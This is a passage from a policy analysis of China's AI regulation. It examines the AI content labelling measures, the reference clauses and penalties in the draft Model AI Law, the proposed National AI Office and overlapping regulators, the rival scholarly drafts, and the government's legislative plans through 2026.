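1. The company puts a visible label on the opening frame and near the player. If the user can download the video, the downloaded file must carry the label too.
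2. The company writes a hidden label into the file's metadata, recording that the content is AI-generated, the company's name or code, and a number for the content.
3. The user declares that AI made the video when posting it.
4. The platform checks the metadata. If it finds the hidden label, it tells viewers that the video is AI-generated. If it finds no hidden label but the user has made a declaration, it tells them that the video may be. If it has neither but detects other signs of AI, it marks the video as suspected AI content.

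The company may give a user a version without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling. The company must then keep a record for at least six months.

DLA Piper notes that the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 sets out the technical requirements of the Measures. The height of label text on an image must be at least 5 per cent of the image's shortest side. A label on a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds. An audio file can carry a spoken notice or a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

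If the legislature had passed version 1.0 in 2023, it would not have needed to amend Article 35 when the visible-label rules changed two years later. The phrase "relevant national regulations" has no date and names no particular rule, so companies would have followed the newer ones. The statute would also have allowed heavier penalties for breaking the CAC's labelling rules. The Labelling Measures set no fines of their own and leave punishment to other laws, whereas a serious breach of Article 35 could bring the Model Law's largest fines.

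The other parts of the Measures fit Article 35 less well. The article calls for prominent marks that alert the public, which does not naturally describe metadata. It also applies to providers of deep synthesis services, and a platform that only hosts other people's videos is not one. The platform's checks and the user's declaration would therefore still depend on the Labelling Measures, without the Model Law's higher penalties.

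The Labelling Measures' rank might also keep them outside Article 35. *中国政府のAI規制* ("The Chinese government's AI regulation"; 金, 2026), a lawyer's compilation, lists them as a normative document, one tier below a departmental rule. In a 2017 interpretation on personal data crimes, China's top court and prosecutors took "relevant national regulations" to mean statutes, State Council regulations and departmental rules. If a court applied that reading to Article 35, the Deep Synthesis Provisions would qualify and the Labelling Measures might not. A court might well read an administrative statute more broadly, since criminal law calls for narrow definitions, but the drafters could easily remove the doubt by defining the phrase.

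### The other reference clauses

Version 1.0 uses the same technique, called a reference clause here, for several other duties. The right-hand column gives examples of current rules that could supply the content of those duties.

| Article | Duty | Possible source of the details |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | Manage security vulnerabilities | 2021 rules on vulnerabilities in network products |
| 34 | Tell users and officials about security incidents | 2025 measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents |
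| 39 | Carry out security assessments | 2018 rules on services that meet the public-opinion test |
| 40 | Carry out ethics reviews | 2023 trial measures and the AI ethics rules of 2026 |
| 43 | Manage foundation-model risks and data | Interim Measures and GB/T 45654-2025 |
| 48 | Deal with data and models when a service closes | Existing data laws, for the data |
| 52 | Undergo a national security review | Cybersecurity review measures |

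Article 12 also uses national regulations to define the work of local AI authorities, and Article 53 requires officials to set deadlines for reviews, filings and permits under those regulations.

Articles 39 and 40 leave the most to existing rules. Each is a single sentence requiring developers and providers to carry out an assessment or review under national rules. Article 39 could mean that every developer and provider needs a security assessment, with the method set out in other rules, or that a company needs one only when another rule requires it. The second reading is more plausible, because the first would require an assessment even for a student's plant-identification app. But on the second reading, Article 39 adds little except a larger fine. Article 52 adds slightly more, because it makes the outcome of a national security review final, as the Data Security Law already does for data.

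Reference clauses let officials change technical requirements without waiting for the legislature, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. But a company could not learn from the statute alone what it had to do, and an agency could make a statutory duty much heavier by rewriting a low-ranking document.

### What would happen to the old rules?

The last three articles of version 1.0 define terms, leave the law's effective date blank, and specify when the National AI Office must publish the negative list. None of them repeals an older rule or provides for a transition.

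The draft has no repeal clause, which is consistent with normal Chinese practice. The legislature normally uses such clauses to repeal its own statutes, as when the Civil Code replaced nine earlier laws in 2021, and ministries withdraw their own rules. China has no earlier AI statute to repeal. The draft's reference clauses also depend on other rules remaining in force. If the law abolished the Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Labelling Measures when it took effect, companies would have to label content but would have no instructions for doing so.

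The CAC's rules would therefore continue to apply except where they conflicted with the new law, which would outrank them. Article 2 of the Algorithm Provisions already gives priority to statutes and State Council regulations that provide otherwise. Version 1.0 has no rule on switching off recommendations, so users would keep their existing right to do so. It would be harder to tell whether a CAC rule still applied where the new law was more lenient. For example, Article 34 of version 1.0 lets a provider withhold notice of a security incident if its response effectively prevented harm to users. If a CAC rule required notice in every case, lawyers could argue over whether the rule contradicted the new law or added to it.

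The lack of a transition clause matters more, because the draft would create a National AI Office to enforce the Model Law while leaving the CAC and its partner ministries responsible for their own rules. Article 12 requires other departments to cooperate but doesn't reassign their powers. Both the Office and the CAC could therefore investigate a company that failed to label a cloned voice, although the Administrative Penalty Law forbids fining it twice for the same act.

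The summary of version 3.0 does not mention repeal or transition. For older rules, it proposes a policy review, in which officials would check whether the rules still suit the technology. Such a review assumes that the old rules survive the new law and that officials will revise them over time. For instance, officials might ask whether a minimum text size for image labels is still useful once AI agents do much of the browsing, and put more weight on metadata. The summary does not name who would carry out the reviews or state whether the CAC would have to change a rule that failed one. If the CAC did not have to, an outdated rule could stay in force even after a critical review.

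## Is one law better than separate rules, and which course has China taken?

A statute could give regulators powers that departmental rules cannot, including much larger fines and authority over AI products that are not online services. It is less clear that China needs to put these powers in a single AI law, or that a new agency would end the overlap between existing ones. So far China has kept its separate rules and added to them. Officials have promised since mid-2026 to speed up work on an AI law, but as of early December the government does not appear to have published a draft.

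### What a statute could add

The difference in rank is clearest in the fines. The Algorithm Provisions cap fines at 100,000 yuan, while version 1.0 of the Model Law allows up to 50 million yuan or 4 per cent of revenue. The CAC could not have set a much higher limit, because a 2021 State Council notice generally bars ministries from creating fines above 100,000 yuan in departmental rules. For example, a video platform with annual revenue of 10 billion yuan that never reviews its algorithms now risks a fine of at most 100,000 yuan under the Provisions. In a serious case, version 1.0 would allow a fine of 400 million yuan for skipping a required audit.

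The gap is smaller where another statute already applies. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of revenue, so a company that illegally trains a model on personal data already risks a slightly larger fine than it would under the Model Law.

Officials can also hurt a company without fining it. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, they took action against more than 3,500 AI products, according to *互联网法治研究报告（2025年）* ("Research report on the rule of law on the internet", 2025), a survey by the state research institute CAICT. The July 2026 digest from the law firm Merits & Tree reports that a similar campaign in 2026 reached more than 14,000 products in its first stage. For a small developer, removal from an app store is probably worse than a fine of 100,000 yuan. Revenue-based fines would matter most for large platforms,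 which officials cannot easily shut down.

The low legal rank of the Interim Measures also limits their use in court. The Measures forbid providers from infringing intellectual property rights when they train models. In Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* ("How should legislation tackle the problems of AI governance?", 2026), the lawyer Zeng Lin explains that judges can use this rule to decide how careful a company should have been, but not as the direct legal basis for finding copyright infringement. Zeng proposes amending the Copyright Law and publishing judicial interpretations and guiding cases, none of which requires an AI law.

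The same is partly true of products. Han Xuzhi wants an AI law to cover products as well as the services that the CAC regulates, with exemptions for pure research, free open-source releases, personal or household use, and military AI. But legislators have begun to deal with self-driving cars separately. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that they reviewed in August 2026 has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Even Cheng Ying, a CAICT engineer who supports an AI law, would leave road tests and liability for medical AI to industry legislation.

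Cheng gives a better reason for consolidation in the symposium by Yang and colleagues, reporting that companies struggle to tell how the assessment of a large model relates to a science ethics review, and that the two partly overlap. China's 2023 trial measures on ethics review help explain the confusion. They require outside experts to re-examine research on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, a criterion close to the public-opinion test. A company can skip this step if another approval procedure already checks ethics, but it has to work out whether its own procedure counts.

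Cheng wants the law to establish one system of assessment and review and to name the regulator in charge. Higher fines or a new chapter in the traffic law would not do this. Version 1.0 of the Model Law would not do so either, because it leaves the details of assessment and review to other national rules.

### Would a National AI Office end the overlap?

Chinese writers use the phrase "nine dragons governing the water" when several agencies claim authority over one subject. AI regulation has this problem because more than one agency enforces the rules. CAICT notes that in July 2025 the industry ministry included generative AI in its official list of enforcement powers, covering inspections of providers and penalties for those that neglect the security of their training data. A chatbot company could therefore deal with the CAC over its filing and with the industry ministry over its training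 data.

The Model Law proposes a National AI Office as the lead authority. According to Zhou's account of version 2.0, the lead authority would write rules and guidelines, organise standards, monitoring and audits, and set up an expert committee to guide ethics reviews.

Mingli Shi, in DigiChina's forum, doubts that creating an office is enough. The Personal Information Protection Law already gives the CAC the role of coordinating privacy supervision, but the market regulator, the industry ministry, the public security ministry and various sector regulators still share the work. Shi concludes that the new Office would need explicit powers to investigate, regulate and enforce, and that the legislature would also have to limit existing agencies' powers.

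Version 1.0 does only half of this, because it gives the Office powers without taking any from other agencies, so Shi's objection still applies. The drafters would also find this problem hard to fix. Qiheng Chen, another contributor to the forum, points out that existing agencies already regulate competition, data privacy and the industries that use AI. Chen thinks legislators need to decide which harms existing laws can't address before they can define the new agency's jurisdiction.

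That test would probably give the Office a narrower job than the drafters intend. If a bank's lending model treats women unfairly, the financial regulator and the CAC may already be able to act, and a third agency would add little. The Office would be more useful for a powerful model that a developer has trained but not yet offered to anyone, because the CAC's generative AI rules do not apply at that stage.

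### Conflicts with data law

Hunter Dorwart, who warned in the same forum about duplicate filings and assessments, also expects friction between the draft and data-protection law. He accepts that companies could handle some of the draft's duties, such as keeping records and assessing impacts, through their existing procedures, but allocating responsibility is more difficult.

Suppose a hospital hires a software firm to run a diagnostic model on patients' records. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, the hospital, which decides how to use the data, has most of the duties, and the firm follows its instructions. Under the Model Law, the firm would be the provider and have most of the duties, while the hospital would be a user. Their contract would need to divide liability under both laws.

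Dorwart adds that the Personal Information Protection Law already restricts harmful automated decisions, though in 2023 he knew of no case in which regulators had enforced those provisions. If that is still true, enforcing them might help people more than enacting a similar right in another statute.

### Does AI change too fast for a general law?

Yao Xu, a governance researcher at Fudan University, argues in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) that an all-encompassing AI law is "by no means the best path" because nobody knows what will follow the current generation of AI. He cites the European Union, which moved early and now has trouble applying its rules on high-risk AI. Yao would prefer regulators to adjust existing rules quickly, and he thinks they should discuss whether to reform generative AI filing. He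 likes the EU's method of sorting AI by risk, so he objects more to the form of its law than to its content.

Zhi Zhenfeng works at the same CASS institute as Zhou but recommends a slower course. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026) ("China proposes to speed up legislation for the healthy development of AI"), he supports rules for particular fields first and a unified law when conditions are ripe, meaning once legislators understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the present rules work. He worries that a law written to cover everything would contain only vague principles. He also expects court cases and local legislation to provide useful experience.

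But Zhi wants to move algorithm filing, transparency rules and security assessments into higher-ranking law "at an appropriate time", and lists this among the priorities for the next three to five years. This is close to Zhou's complaint about rank, so they seem to disagree mainly about timing.

Waiting also has risks. Several experts interviewed by Procuratorate Daily mentioned the Collingridge dilemma, a problem from the philosophy of technology. Early in a technology's life, governments can change its course fairly easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time they understand the harm, the technology has spread and regulation is expensive. The newspaper reports an initial consensus among scholars that China should neither attempt an all-embracing law in one step nor leave the technology unregulated.

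A framework law could satisfy much of that consensus. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径* ("AI legislation: EU experience and China's path"), recommend a general part for common principles, supplemented by specific provisions. Zheng Zhifeng, writing in the symposium by Yang and colleagues, expects an AI law to leave gaps, as even the far more mature Civil Code does. He would postpone unsettled questions, such as who owns data, and let other laws deal with particular uses of AI.

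The objection about speed is strong against a statute full of technical requirements but weak against a framework of this kind, because officials could still change the details in lower-ranking rules. The Model Law already relies on such rules for labels and several other duties. But companies would still have to find and reconcile those rules, which is what they complained about to Cheng.

### The rival drafts

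The Scholars' draft would also create a general law, but without the Model Law's advance permits. Zhang Linghan explains in the symposium that the draft has a category of "critical AI", which includes AI used in critical information infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of capability. Companies that develop or provide such systems would have extra duties on internal organisation, risk assessment, disclosure and emergencies.

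Regulators would grade AI by its importance to economic and social development and the harm it could do. Version 1.0 of the Model Law uses nearly the same criteria for its negative list but, unlike the other proposal, would make a company wait for permission.

The Scholars' draft also puts more sector-specific provisions in the statute. By Zheng's count, it addresses nine uses of AI, including medical AI, biometric recognition, self-driving cars and social credit. It also has a chapter on individuals' rights, including equality, privacy and the right to refuse. The draft itself might therefore give more protection to people affected by algorithms, whereas the Model Law leaves much of that protection to the CAC's rules. However, the statute would be longer, and the legislature would have to amend it as those uses changed.

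A third proposal, from Zhejiang University, appeared in autumn 2026. Version 1.0 has 99 articles in eight chapters, cut from 174, according to a Red Star News report of 1 October. Scholars told Caixin, a business news outlet, that it responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms. Cheng reported very similar complaints two years earlier, so the rules issued in between do not seem to have solved the problem.

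### From a promised bill to a general aim

The State Council and the legislature publish annual plans listing the laws they intend to work on. An AI law became less prominent in these plans after 2024.

| Plan | What it provides on AI |
|---|---|
| State Council, 2023 | An AI Law among the drafts it is preparing to submit to the legislature |
| State Council, 2024 | The same |
| Legislature, 2025 | Research and drafting on AI's "healthy development", with no bill named |
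| State Council, 2026 | A promise in the preface to speed up "comprehensive legislation", with no AI bill listed |
| Legislature, 2026 | "Healthy development" again, for review if circumstances allow |

The State Council's promise for 2026 is more ambitious than its list of bills. The translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists 14 bills due for submission, each with a named drafting agency, and another 28 in preparation. None of them is an AI law. The legislature's 2026 plan has 15 bills already under review and 19 due for a first reading, and it puts AI in a lower category of preparatory projects.

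Officials' statements became firmer during the year. In March, Zhao Leji, the head of the legislature, promised to step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). On 31 July, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up the legislative process for the AI Law, the technology news site TMTPost reported.

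According to Caixin, on 3 November Wang Ruomeng, another official at the commission, promised faster work on "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation and also promised legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The government therefore seems to want a general law alongside separate rules. Three days later, the legislature's Standing Committee passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities. Its only AI decision reported in People's Daily Online's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) was to ratify an agreement establishing a World AI Cooperation Organization.

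### The rules China has added

While the AI law was pending, the legislature added its clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law as Article 20. Besides the general commitments on ethics and oversight, the article commits the state to supporting basic AI research. It also gives ministries a statutory provision to cite when they write AI rules. But it names no lead regulator and sets no fines for AI companies, so it provides little of what Zhou wants from a higher-ranking law.

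The AI ethics-review measures of April 2026 have more practical content. According to CAICT, the draft that the industry ministry released for consultation in August 2025 covered universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies. It set out ordinary, simplified and emergency procedures and included a list of projects that outside experts must re-examine. Ethics review can begin while a system is still in the laboratory, so it covers some work that falls outside the CAC's rules on public services. It also adds to the procedures that Cheng wanted to combine.

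Other new rules are narrower. Under the 2025 measures on face recognition, an organisation cannot make a face scan the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would work equally well. The financial regulator issued guidance on AI in banking and insurance in June 2026, according to Merits & Tree, and the rules on AI companions took effect in July. In July, the cities of Hangzhou and Xiamen also consulted on draft regulations to promote their AI industries. Outlook, a state news magazine, described local legislation in October as a way to explore options for future safety rules.

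Some official plans resemble the Model Law. Version 3.0 provides for ethics governance across a technology's whole life cycle, and in November Wang promised safety standards and ethical norms with the same scope. However, China had already adopted general measures on ethics review in 2023, and no source shows that officials took the idea from Zhou's group.

Zhou's recent comments are too general to show whether he still wants a single statute. *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (Cao, 2026) quotes a December 2025 article in which Zhou called a sound legal framework a "safety valve" for AI. In the same news report, Zhang Yi, a member of China's top political advisory body, explicitly called for a dedicated AI law because the current rules are scattered and lack coordinated oversight.
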